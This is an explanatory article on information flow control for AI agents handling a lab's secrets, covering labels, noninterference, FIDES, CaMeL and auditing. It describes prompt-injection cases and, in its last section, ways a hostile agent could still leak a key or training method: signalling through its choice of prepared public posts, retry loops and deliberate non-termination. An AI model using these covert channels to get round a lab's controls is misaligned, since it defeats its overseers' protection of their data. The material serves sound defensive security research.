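# Information flow control for AI agents that handle a lab's sensitive data

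## What does it mean to label data and control where it flows?

Information flow control uses software to control where data, and anything computed from it, may go. The software attaches a label to each piece of data, usually a record of who may read it. When a program combines or rewrites labelled data, the software derives the result's label from the labels of the inputs. Before the result goes out in an email, a web form or a log file, the software checks its label against the destination, which researchers call a sink, and blocks the transfer if the label does not allow it.

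Information flow control took shape in the 1970s, when the US military wanted to store documents with different classifications on one shared computer. Interest has returned with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The model requests a tool, such as a file search, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and either requests another tool or gives its answer. Every request passes through ordinary code before the tool runs, which makes that code a natural place to check labels.

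### What a lab wants to keep in

An AI developer's most obvious secret is its models' weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. RAND, a US research organisation, has called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company. A lab can at least keep weights on a few guarded servers, because they are a single digital object.

Training methods are harder to keep secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that such know-how sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and that some of it fits in a few lines of code or a short conversation. It is also valuable. They report that for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Their main recommendation is to compartmentalise, so that few people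 and machines hold a complete secret. A lab also needs to protect its unpublished results and its credentials, the passwords and keys that give programs access to other systems. A credential may be only a few dozen characters long, and anyone who obtains it may be able to reach everything else.

An agent that can't read a lab's sensitive data is not much use inside the lab. Suppose a training run diverges, meaning that the model's error rises sharply when it should be falling, and a researcher asks an agent to find out why. The agent can read public documentation for the training software, an experiment log open to all staff, and a file describing a secret training method that only team A may see. It can post to a public issue tracker, a staff channel and team A's own channel. The cause may well be a conflict between the secret method and some documented quirk of the software, and an agent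 without the file would never find it.

### Why permission to read is not enough

Access control, the usual way to protect files, decides who may open what. In its textbook form, it is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the permitted operations in the cells. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) points out that this leaves a gap, because anyone with permission to read a file can typically copy its contents and pass them on in any way they like. The agent in the example needs permission to read the method file and to post to the public tracker. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but the table doesn't connect them, so it doesn't prevent the agent from posting the file's contents.

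The gap mattered less with paper documents, because the authorities had vetted whoever held a document outside its safe. Landwehr observed that a shared computer, unlike a safe or a pencil, is not passive. A program that displays a document could also save a copy for the programmer who wrote it, without the user knowing. An agent built on a language model adds further risks, because it may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection), or misread a request and send the wrong information to the wrong place.

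Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in the 1970s that no general procedure can inspect the table in advance and determine, for every such system, whether a permission could ever reach someone who shouldn't have it. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning looked for restrictions that make security easy to determine, and found them by separating the right to access information from the right to disseminate it. Denning thought a practical system needs both access control and flow control.

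### Labels, joins and the lattice

Denning's model has objects (files, variables, even users), processes that move information between them, and labels, which it calls "security classes". A relation defines whether information with one label may flow to an object with another, and an operator gives the label of anything computed from two labelled inputs. Information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. This includes much more than copying, since a summary, a translation and an average all carry information from their sources.

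For the training run, the simplest label is a set of permitted readers. Costa and colleagues use such labels for agents. Under their rule, an agent may send data to a sink only if everyone who can read the sink is also permitted to read the data. If S is the set of permitted readers of the data and R is the set of readers of the sink, the condition is R ⊆ S.

Reader sets combine by intersection. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text that draws on both. The agent's three sources therefore give

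everyone ∩ all staff ∩ team A = team A

and the checks at the sinks come out as follows.

| Text derived from | Permitted readers | Public issue tracker | Staff channel | Team A's channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation and log | All staff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation, log and method file | Team A | No | No | Yes |

The sinks keep the same labels throughout, while the label on the agent's draft depends on what went into it. Denning calls these static and dynamic binding, and warns against making everything dynamic, because an unclassified user could then raise their own clearance by reading top secret data. Early in the job, when the agent has read only the documentation, it can post a question to the public tracker. Once the agent has opened the method file, the software refuses the same question, at least if it treats whatever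 a model writes as something that may draw on everything the model has read. Access control lacks dynamic binding, so an access table would either allow the question both times or refuse it both times.

Intersection is one example of a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as each of the labels combined. "Least restrictive" matters, since a label permitting no readers at all would be perfectly safe and perfectly useless. Denning argued that labels with a join must form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Most of the argument comes from asking what a program could do anyway:

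- If data may move from a to b, and from b to c, a program can make both moves in turn. Forbidding the direct move from a to c would achieve nothing, so the ordering has to be transitive.
- If a program may store a + b in c, it may in effect store a there, because it can run the same sum with b set to zero. The label of a result must therefore be at least as strict as the label of each input.
- If a and b may each flow separately to places with c's label, a program can copy both there and combine them on the spot. So the label of the combination need be no stricter than that.

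This means the software needs only one join and one comparison to check a text, however many inputs the text has. If each step is secure, any sequence of steps is also secure, so nobody has to foresee the agent's whole plan.

Reader sets are one choice of lattice among several. The military levels are ordered from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. Denning's other example uses sets of properties, so a file holding medical and financial records may flow only to places marked for both. Real military labels combine a level with compartments such as NUCLEAR, and a lab could likewise combine a sensitivity level with a list of projects.

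A join can give a collection of data too low a label. Landwehr gives the example of a picture of the Statue of Liberty and a separate caption, "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified while the pair is top secret, yet the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified. A lab would have the same problem with a dozen log entries that are harmless individually but together reveal a training method. Someone has to notice this and label the collection by hand.

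### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, a program copies or transforms secret data into an output. In an implicit flow, the program's choice of action reveals information. Denning's example is the line `if a = 0 then b := c`. When a is zero, the line copies c into b, which is an explicit flow from c. There is also an implicit flow from a to b, even when a is not zero and nothing is copied, because anyone who sees that b has not changed may conclude that a was not zero.

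The agent can do the same thing. Suppose it files a prewritten request on the public tracker only if the method file names a certain optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training). An outsider who knows this rule and sees the request learns which optimiser team A uses, even though the request contains no secret text.

Implicit flows are awkward because software that updates labels only when data moves will miss some of them. Denning gives a short program, due to J. S. Fenton, in which a is secret and b and c start out public:

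1. Set b and c to false.
2. If a is false, set c to true.
3. If c is false, set b to true.

When a is true, step 2 does nothing, so c stays false and public, and step 3 sets b to true after checking only public data. When a is false, step 2 makes c true and secret, step 3 does nothing, and b stays false. Either way, b ends up equal to the secret but labeled public. One repair is to label c secret after step 2 whether or not the assignment ran, which requires a compiler to work out beforehand which assignments could run. A compiler can do this for code whose branches it can read, but a language model doesn't come with a list of the choices it could make.

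### No read up, no write down

Denning's lattice generalised rules that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had already written for the US Air Force at the MITRE Corporation. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates them precisely. Each user has a fixed clearance and a current working level, which may be lower, and each file has a classification. Leaving out some detail, the rules are:

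- **No read up:** a user may read a file only if clearance(user) ≥ classification(file).
- **No write down:** a user may write to a file only if classification(file) ≥ current level(user).

Bell and LaPadula banned writing down because a malicious program could read a secret file and put the contents into a container with a lower label. People with high clearances write unclassified memos all the time, and they can still do so under the ban by working at a lower level, where they can't read the secret files. Bell and LaPadula also exempted "trusted subjects", which the system relies on to put information only where it belongs. They accepted that the ban was stricter than military practice required.

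Under these rules, an agent working at team A's level could read all three sources and post only to team A's channel. At the public level, it could use the tracker but read only the documentation. Such rules are blunt, but Denning noted that they stop implicit flows as well as explicit ones, because everything a process reads is at or below its own level and everything it writes to is at or above it. The ban on writing to a lower level is easy to leave out. From the published description of ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system with security labels, Denning found that a program with top secret clearance could write top secret data into an existing unclassified file.

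### Noninterference

Bell and LaPadula defined security in terms of reading and writing but, as Rushby remarks, never formally defined either. A system could therefore follow their rules and still leak data through something nobody had counted as writing. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) starts instead from what an observer can see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

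To put that as a formula, let w be any history of commands that users might give the system, and let purge(w) be the same history with every command from group G deleted. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after history w. Then G does not interfere with group H if and only if

view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w)) for every history w and every user u in H.

Suppose that G is team A, whose commands write the secret method file, and H is the public. Noninterference requires that the issue tracker look the same if team A's commands are deleted from the history and everything is run again. Later work uses a more general version, in which changing the secrets must not change anything an outside observer can see. If the agent asks one fewer question on the tracker because the secret file already answered it, noninterference has failed, even though the agent posted no text from the file.

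That standard is very demanding for a system that must act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues conclude that enforcing it on an agent would in effect ban any tool call that might write somewhere public after any call that might have read a secret. They settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that rules out explicit flows but allows implicit ones. An agent with explicit secrecy cannot paste the method file into the tracker, but an observer may still learn something from the choice and order of its tool calls, or from covert channels such as timing.

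### Trust in the data, and changing a label

The labels described so far track confidentiality, or who may read data. Labels can also track integrity, or who may have influenced it. For integrity, the sets of people combine by union. If three people could have written one source and two others could have written a second, any of the five may have influenced a text that draws on both. The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Confidentiality and integrity labels are independent. The public documentation is safe to send anywhere, but if outsiders can edit it, a lab may not want it to determine whether the agent deletes a saved copy of the model. Costa and colleagues therefore give each piece of data both labels, and one of their example policies allows an action with serious consequences only when the decision to take it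 was based on trusted data alone.

People sometimes have good reason to override a label. Declassification means deliberately lowering a confidentiality label, with authorisation. For example, a member of team A might read the agent's diagnosis, find that it contains nothing but a mistyped setting, and release it to the staff channel. Endorsement means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted, as when an engineer checks a fix from the public documentation and lets the agent apply it.

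## How are labels carried through an agent built on a language model?

To label a result, software has to know which inputs went into it. This is easy for ordinary code. When a line adds x and y, an interpreter can give the sum the join of their labels, and it can apply a rule like that to every operation in the language. A language model instead receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and each token it writes can depend on all the tokens before it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that every input taints the output. If the agent reads team A's method file and then writes "the run will restart at noon", the sentence probably doesn't depend on the file, but nobody can confirm that by looking at the model.

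The safe default is therefore to label everything a model writes with the join of the labels of everything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats anything more precise as an open research problem. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes supporting software for agents. The software applies this default and never drops a label merely because the model seems not to have used the input.

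This rule is crude, but it is useful to a lab because it works however the model rewords the text. The software doesn't examine the text, so if the model translated the method file into Finnish, or spelled it out in the first letters of a poem's lines, the output would still carry team A's label. The rule's weakness is label creep, in which strict labels spread until the software blocks most useful actions.

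### One turn of the loop in FIDES

The system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. Besides the integrity and confidentiality labels on each message, the software keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything in the current conversation. In its simplest form, one turn goes like this:

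1. The software sends the conversation to the model and gives the reply the context label.
2. If the reply requests a tool, the request and every argument the model wrote get the same label.
3. The software checks the labelled request against the lab's policy. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run.
4. If the check passes, the tool runs, and the software works out a label for the result.
5. The software adds the result to the conversation and joins its label to the context label.

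Writing ⊔ for the join, the rule in step 4 is

label(result) = label(request) ⊔ labels(arguments) ⊔ labels(stored data the tool may read)

The software also gives this label to any stored data that the tool may have changed. If the agent saves a note about the secret method, the note belongs to team A. An agent that opens the note next week picks up the label again, as long as the storage keeps labels.

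A label can cover a whole result or just one field. For example, an email system may be able to verify a sender's address, while the body of the email remains untrusted. The developer's instructions and the user's request are labeled trusted and public by default. A lab would need to mark a request as secret whenever a researcher pastes secret material into it.

In the published pseudocode, a failed check ends the run. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, the model instead receives a message that the call was refused, and it can try something else. In both versions, the check depends only on the labels and the policy, so any argument the model gives for the call has no effect on the result.

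### Two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 3. The trusted action policy lets a tool with serious consequences run only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted flow policy applies the comparison of reader sets to each argument that a tool sends out.

Permitted flow doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the harm. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. A public report contains a hidden instruction to open a file of credentials and post the contents as a comment. If the model follows the instruction, the policy allows it to open the file, but doing so changes the context label to private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment.

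Trusted action without permitted flow would let a secret out whenever the conversation contains only trusted data, on the assumption that somebody meant to release it. That assumption is reasonable if the worry is an outside attacker, but poor for a lab that doesn't want to depend on the agent's intentions, since a model might leak something without any attacker prompting it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* includes an example policy with this weakness, for posting to a chat channel. The policy allows the message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it checks whether the channel's members may read the text, and asks a person if some of them may not. A lab that doesn't want to depend on the agent's intentions would want the policy to check who can read the message every time.

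### The training run without variables

In the example of the diverging training run, the context label rises quickly. Suppose the public documentation is untrusted, because outsiders can edit it, while the experiment log and the method file are trusted. The agent also has a tool that restarts the run. The lab applies the trusted-action policy to the restart and the permitted-flow policy to anything the agent posts.

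| Step | What happens | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the researcher's request | Starts the conversation | Trusted, everyone |
| Read the documentation | Text enters the conversation | Untrusted, everyone |
| Post a question on the public tracker | Check passes | Untrusted, everyone |
| Read the experiment log | Text enters the conversation | Untrusted, all staff |
| Read the method file | Text enters the conversation | Untrusted, team A |
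| Post the diagnosis in team A's channel | Check passes | Untrusted, team A |
| Tell the staff channel that the run is on hold | Check fails | Untrusted, team A |
| Restart the run | Check fails | Untrusted, team A |

Both refusals are frustrating. The staff message contains no secret, but the model wrote it after reading one. The restart fails because of a documentation page that the agent read at the start.

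Nothing in this loop lowers the context label, which Microsoft lists as a limitation of the released version. Once an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it.

### Hiding results in variables

FIDES slows label creep by keeping restricted data out of the conversation. When a tool returns data that would raise the context label, the software stores the data and its label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The context label doesn't change because the model hasn't read the data. Data that wouldn't raise the label goes directly into the conversation.

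The model can still use data hidden from it by passing the name of the variable that holds the data to another tool. The software then fetches the contents and checks them under their own label, so the parts of a single request can have different labels. For example, a lab might require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient be trusted, but allow the body to contain untrusted text.

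Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls can solve it whatever the data are. For some of these tasks, such as forwarding the three newest emails, the agent only needs to pass sealed variables around. A model must read the contents for others, such as summarising those emails, and for tasks in which the data determine the next step. FIDES offers two ways for a model to read a variable.

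The first is a tool called `inspect`, which copies a variable into the conversation and joins its label to the context label. The other is `query_llm`, which passes variables to a quarantined model, a separate model with no tools. This follows a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The quarantined model answers a question about the variables, and the software puts the answer in a new variable. The new variable's label is the join of the context label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read. Malicious text may trick the quarantined model into a wrong answer, but the model cannot act on an instruction, and its answer is no more trusted than its inputs.

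The planner, the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next, chooses whether to use the quarantined model or bring variables into its own conversation. FIDES instructs it to try the quarantined model first and to bring variables in only if that fails (the instructions are reprinted in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). Security doesn't depend on the planner following these instructions, because a planner that inspects every variable ends up with a strict context label and fewer permitted actions.

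### Answers of limited size

When the planner needs only one small fact from a hidden document, it can require the quarantined model to answer in a set form, such as yes or no, an item from a fixed list, or free text. The software can enforce this through constrained decoding, which limits the model at each step to tokens that fit the form.

Costa and colleagues make this form, or type, part of the label. They order the types by how much information each can carry:

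yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

Here ⊑ means "no stricter than". A yes/no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among three items at most about 1.6 bits, while free text has no fixed limit. Types combine like other labels, so joining a yes/no answer with free text from an equally restricted source gives free text.

A yes/no answer holds only one bit, which is too little for an injected instruction. A policy may therefore let an untrusted yes/no answer, but not untrusted text, influence a serious action. A policy could also use the answer's type to decide whether to release a secret answer, but the joined label would still be "yes/no" after the planner had read a hundred such answers.

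### The training run with variables

With variables, the same job looks quite different. The context label is the planner's, and the names in code type are variables.

| Step | What happens | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the researcher's request | Starts the conversation | Trusted, everyone |
| Read the documentation | Goes into `docs` (untrusted, everyone) | Trusted, everyone |
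| Read the experiment log | Goes into `log` (trusted, all staff) | Trusted, everyone |
| Read the method file | Goes into `method` (trusted, team A) | Trusted, everyone |
| Have the quarantined model write a question from `docs` | Goes into `question` (untrusted, everyone) | Trusted, everyone |
| Post `question` on the public tracker | Check passes | Trusted, everyone |
| Have the quarantined model find the cause from all three sources | Goes into `diagnosis` (untrusted, team A) | Trusted, everyone |
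| Post `diagnosis` in team A's channel | Check passes | Trusted, everyone |
| Tell the staff channel that the run is on hold | Check passes | Trusted, everyone |
| Ask the quarantined model whether `diagnosis` supports a restart | Goes into `restart` (untrusted, team A, yes/no) | Trusted, everyone |
| Inspect `restart` | Answer enters the conversation | Untrusted, team A, yes/no |
| Restart the run | Check passes only if the policy accepts untrusted yes/no answers | Untrusted, team A, yes/no |

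The agent can now post a public question after fetching the method file, because the model that wrote the question saw only the documentation. It can also send the staff message. The chat system's confirmation that it posted `diagnosis` inherits team A's label, so the software hides the confirmation too.

The last few steps show that variables stop helping when the planner must base a decision on secret data, because it then has to read at least some of that data. Once it has inspected `restart`, it can no longer tell all staff that the run is restarting, unless the policy has an exception for yes/no answers.

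The second table follows the published algorithm, but Costa and colleagues did not test all of it. Their experiments created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and left out constrained decoding. Microsoft's released version also hides only untrusted content automatically. In that version, the documentation would go into a variable, but the log and the method file would enter the conversation. The context would end up trusted but private, so the restart would pass and the staff message would fail. Hiding secrets from the planner is more valuable to a lab than hiding untrusted content, but there is less evidence for it.

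The released version's defaults also protect better against prompt injection than against leaks of secrets. According to Microsoft's documentation, a tool result without a label counts as untrusted and public. If nobody labelled the tool that reads the method file, the software would treat the file as public, so a lab would need to change the default.

### Plans, forks and subagents

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) divides the work in a similar way, but its planner writes a whole program instead of choosing one tool at a time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a privileged model that receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, and a quarantined model that handles untrusted content and returns values in a required format. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may have it, and a policy function checks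 every tool call before it runs. For the training run, before seeing any of the three sources, the privileged model would write the steps for fetching them, getting a diagnosis and posting it. Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

When a plan is written as code, the interpreter can inspect its branches, which it can't do with a model's private choices. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails an outsider only if an account balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks this implicit flow because the condition depends on secret data.

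But the protection is incomplete because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. A version of Fenton's three-step program from the 1970s therefore still leaks a secret bit. Garby and colleagues also note that FIDES has a proof only for one fixed loop, while CaMeL can run whatever program its planner writes but has no comparable proof.

*SPA* (2026) also starts from a plan. Its checker goes through the plan in order, and each step inside a branch or loop takes on the label of the condition that controls it. If the plan has the agent post on the public tracker only when team A's method file names a certain optimiser, the post gets team A's label even if its text is harmless.

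Other designs avoid a permanent split between two models. In the programming language that Garby and colleagues propose, a conversation carries the join of the labels of the messages sent to the model. A program can `fork` the conversation, work in a temporary copy, and then return to the original. The agent could read the method file in a fork, bring back a diagnosis labelled for team A, and continue in the original conversation, which is still public. A `clear` command empties the conversation and resets its label.

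*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads restricted data use tools, which FIDES's quarantined model cannot do. This model is a subagent, and its context label rises as it reads. A subagent that had read the method file could still search team A's other files and post in team A's channel, but it couldn't post anywhere with a wider audience. The main agent receives the subagent's answer sealed, and the main agent's label rises only if it opens it. This design seems better suited to investigating a failed training run, where it is hard to know in advance which files will matter.

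### Dropping the labels of inputs that didn't matter

All of these designs assume that a model's output may depend on everything in its conversation. Siddiqui and colleagues instead try to find out which inputs it needed. Suppose an agent has read all three sources and drafts a message for staff. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the draft that the model wrote with the full set of documents.
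2. Pick a more permissive label, such as "all staff", and set aside every document with a stricter label. Here that removes the method file.
3. Measure how probable the draft is under the model with the remaining documents.
4. If the draft is nearly as probable as before, have the model write the message again from the remaining documents alone.
5. Throw away the original draft and return the new message with the more permissive label.

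The test in step 4 is

U(full set) − U(reduced set) ≤ λ

where U is a score that rises as the draft becomes more probable, and λ is the loss that the user will tolerate. If the draft fails the test, the original label stands.

Step 5 makes this approach safe because the model that wrote the returned message never saw the method file. If the estimate of influence is wrong, or an attacker has manipulated it, the message may be worse, but it won't contain the file's contents. A simpler alternative is to ask the model which documents it used and label the original draft accordingly. This lacks the same protection, so it is a poor choice if the model might leak data deliberately.

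Rewriting the message still leaves implicit flows. The software compares the reduced set with the full one, so its decision to grant a permissive label depends on the secret documents. A staff member who receives the message can infer that the method file made little difference to it. The technique therefore preserves explicit secrecy but not noninterference.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested how often the method finds the right label, using Llama-2 models that are now very old. Of 40 conversations with tool-using agents, 20 allowed a more permissive label. The method found it in 17 of those 20 with the small model and 19 with the large one, while asking the model which documents it had used succeeded in 9 and 16, respectively. On a set of news articles, when the label could be improved, the method improved it in only 57% of cases with the small model and 39% with the large one. The results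 also depended heavily on the choice of λ.

The method needs extra model calls to search for a better label. The search is small when the only labels are secret and public, but if each document has its own label, the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. This could be a problem for a lab that divides its secrets among many projects. An attacker can also add distracting material that prevents the software from improving a label, in which case the lab loses useful work but not secrecy. If a message's recipients are already known, the software can skip the search and give the model only the documents they may read.

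### Reconstructing the flow afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint. After a run finishes, NeuroTaint examines the record, including the tool calls, their results and the model's written reasoning, and estimates which sources influenced which sinks. It doesn't label the model's output while the agent works. It can follow a source through the agent's long-term memory into a later session because it saves the link between the stored text and its origin.

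NeuroTaint checks the data sent in each call to a sink for signs of the source. It first looks for a random marker that it attached to the source earlier, then for shared strings of characters, similar meaning, and similar meaning to a single passage of a long document. If it finds none of these, it uses another model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained nothing relevant. This last check is aimed at implicit flows.

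Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. By their count, FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

The comparison makes FIDES look worse than it is. A label in FIDES means that data may have flowed, so FIDES is working as intended when it puts a cautious label on a harmless message. Some of the misses are also puzzling. In one, the agent follows instructions in a poisoned search result and sends its research to an attacker's server. In the loop that Costa and colleagues published, the search result would make the context untrusted, and a trusted-action policy would refuse the call. Cai and colleagues say their version of FIDES relies on known paths between tools, which may explain the difference.

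NeuroTaint can identify the particular source behind a message. Because it audits a run after the data has left, it never blocks harmless work, but it can't prevent a leak either. Its results also rest on thresholds and confidence scores, so they come with no guarantee. Ten of the 13 misses came from flows in which repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the resemblance to the source. An agent trying to leak a training method could paraphrase it repeatedly on purpose. Cai and colleagues assume an outside attacker and exclude some forms of disguised text, such as lookalike characters. The audit is a quick way to find accidental leaks, averaging a quarter of a second per run, but a lab shouldn't rely on it to catch an agent that is hiding what it sends.

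## Do the labels hold if the agent itself wants to leak?

An audit after a run can miss an agent that hides what it sends, so a lab needs checks that stop the leak beforehand. Labels stop the agent from sending out secret text because the software computes each label without consulting the model. In most published designs, though, the agent could still reveal a secret through its choice of which actions to take among those the policy allows. A stricter rule, which bars a process from sending anything outside once it has read a secret, closes most of that gap. The FIDES paper considers this rule too restrictive, but FIDES was designed to defend against someone other than the agent.

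### Whom the designers had in mind

Most of these systems come from research on prompt injection, where the adversary is whoever wrote the malicious web page or email. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues assume that "the agent configuration, including LLMs, system messages and tool descriptions are trusted and public". Their adversary can tamper with the data that tools fetch and can watch the effects of some tool calls. They also note that a model may cause similar harm by mistake.

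*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, published in February 2026 by an overlapping team, makes the same assumption. It states that "the user, planner's LLM, and the tool implementations are trusted", as in earlier agents with information flow control. Its policy for tools that send data out therefore has the same weakness as Microsoft's example for chat channels, which is that an agent in a trusted context may send anything to anyone.

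Other work on agent permissions is often vaguer about its threat model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 systems and finds that six give no threat model. The review places attacks through outside data in a broader category where the agent is "benign-but-fallible". An agent that leaks on purpose is a harder case than one that makes mistakes or is attacked through outside data.

Even a careful security proof may not hold when the agent itself wants to leak. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions from outsiders. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak. This works well for a calendar assistant, which is supposed to tell people when its user is free. But Dongol assumes that a trusted planner wrote the plan.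 If a hostile model had written it, the reference agent would leak too, so the leak wouldn't count. Dongol also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, and leaves for later work any model that inspects a secret before deciding when to act.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It treats the model that runs the agent as "potentially byzantine, including a fully cooperating attacker", where "byzantine" means that the model may behave in any way at all. The paper's system, TACIT, never shows secrets to that model.

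A proof may not need every assumption in its threat model. The formal analysis of FIDES treats the model as a function that takes a conversation and returns a reply. It requires this function to be deterministic, but it doesn't require the model to be well-meaning. A lab can therefore ask how much protection the FIDES guarantee would give if the model were hostile.

### What explicit secrecy permits

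The guarantee is explicit secrecy. To state it, take one run of the agent and write down the tool calls it made, in order, with their arguments. This gives a fixed script, whose effect on the stored data is a function g. Now let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

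Replaying the same script with different secrets must produce the same public data. A script fails this test if it calls a tool that copies the method file into the public tracker, because a different file would put different text there.

Explicit secrecy doesn't restrict how the agent chooses its script. Suppose, before opening the method file, the agent has the quarantined model write two harmless questions from the public documentation. The software stores them in variables with public labels. The planner then reads the method file, and posts the first question if the file names a certain optimiser and the second if it doesn't. Both scripts post fixed, public text, so both satisfy explicit secrecy. But an accomplice who knows what each question signals learns whether team A uses that optimiser.

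If the agent prepared 16 questions instead of two, each choice of which one to post would convey four bits, so 32 posts could convey a 128-bit key. None of the posts would contain text from the file that holds the key.

FIDES allows this because its permitted-flow policy checks the label on the data in each argument, and the prepared questions are still public. The software also records a label for the decision to make the call. By this point that label is team A's, but the permitted-flow policy doesn't compare it with the sink's readers.

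Garby and colleagues add a more basic criticism: explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a language model. The formal definition counts the conversation as part of the program. Taken literally, it would treat a secret that the model had read and retyped as a fixed string in the program, and would let the model send it. FIDES's label check still blocks that message, because everything the model writes gets the context label.

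Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because they consider full noninterference too restrictive. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, made the same compromise. This compromise is reasonable against prompt injection, where an outsider would have to get the model to use a code, but a hostile agent could work out a code for itself.

### Two known flaws in monitors

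Software has to label the agent's decisions as well as its data to catch implicit flows. It usually does this with a program-counter label, which is the join of the labels of everything that influenced which line of the program is now running. A step inside a branch then carries the label of the condition that controls it, as in *SPA*.

A branch that the program doesn't take can leak a secret, as in Fenton's three-step program. In the version that Garby and colleagues used against CaMeL, the secret is whether a bank balance is above a threshold. When it is, the program skips an assignment that would have changed a flag's label from public to secret. The program then reads the flag to decide whether to email an outsider, and CaMeL allows the email because the flag is still labelled public.

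An agent's conversation can leak in the same way. In another of their examples, a program sends a model a message saying that x is false, then sends a second message saying that x is true, but only if a secret is true. Finally, it prompts the model for x. Raising the conversation's label when the second message is sent doesn't prevent the leak, because if the secret is false, the program never sends that message, so the conversation stays public and the answer reveals the secret. LLMbda, the language that Garby and colleagues designed, stops the program at the second message because code running under a secret label may not change anything that is still public.

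An observer who sees that the program stopped can also infer that the secret was true. Most monitors tolerate a leak of about one bit per run. The leak becomes serious if ordinary, unlabelled code restarts the program after each failure, as CaMeL's retry loop does. Suppose the first attempt stops if the first bit of a password is 1, the second stops if the second bit is 1, and so on. Each attempt begins with a clean label, but the surrounding code can detect which attempts failed, so it can recover a 128-bit password after 128 attempts.

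CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, which reduces the leak but comes with no formal guarantee. Two other designs apply the same rules to the retry loop as to everything else. *Language-Based Agent Control* requires the surrounding code, including its retry logic, to be in the same checked language as the code the agent writes. Garby and colleagues' own agent writes and debugs its plan in a simulated world with made-up data and runs it on real data only once it works, so failures during debugging can't reveal real secrets.

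### What Garby and colleagues proved

LLMbda comes with a proof, verified by the proof-checking software Lean, that secrets don't affect public results except by changing whether a run finishes. Garby and colleagues call this property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

To see what it means, take two starting points that look identical to an outside observer and differ only in their secrets. A model's replies are random, so each starting point leads to various visible outcomes with various probabilities. Call the two sets of probabilities μ and ν. Each may add up to less than 1, because some runs go on forever or stop at a failed check. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set, ω, which also adds up to at most 1, such that

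μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every visible outcome q.

If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and the observer learns nothing. Any difference between μ and ν must come from runs that don't finish.

The proof constructs ω from a version of the program that replaces each computation with a blank as soon as its label becomes secret. This version can't depend on the secrets, so it behaves the same from both starting points. It also produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real program does.

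The theorem implies a limit on the leak:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here div is the probability that a run doesn't finish, and Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If 2% of runs don't finish for every value of the secret, Δ is at most 0.02.

This limit is less reassuring if the agent is hostile, because it can get stuck on purpose. Suppose it always gets stuck when a secret bit is 1 and always finishes when the bit is 0. The limit is then 0.5, and anyone who can see whether the agent finished learns the bit. A lab would have to cap the number of attempts as well. If nothing leaves during an attempt, and outsiders learn only whether it finished, five attempts reveal at most five bits.

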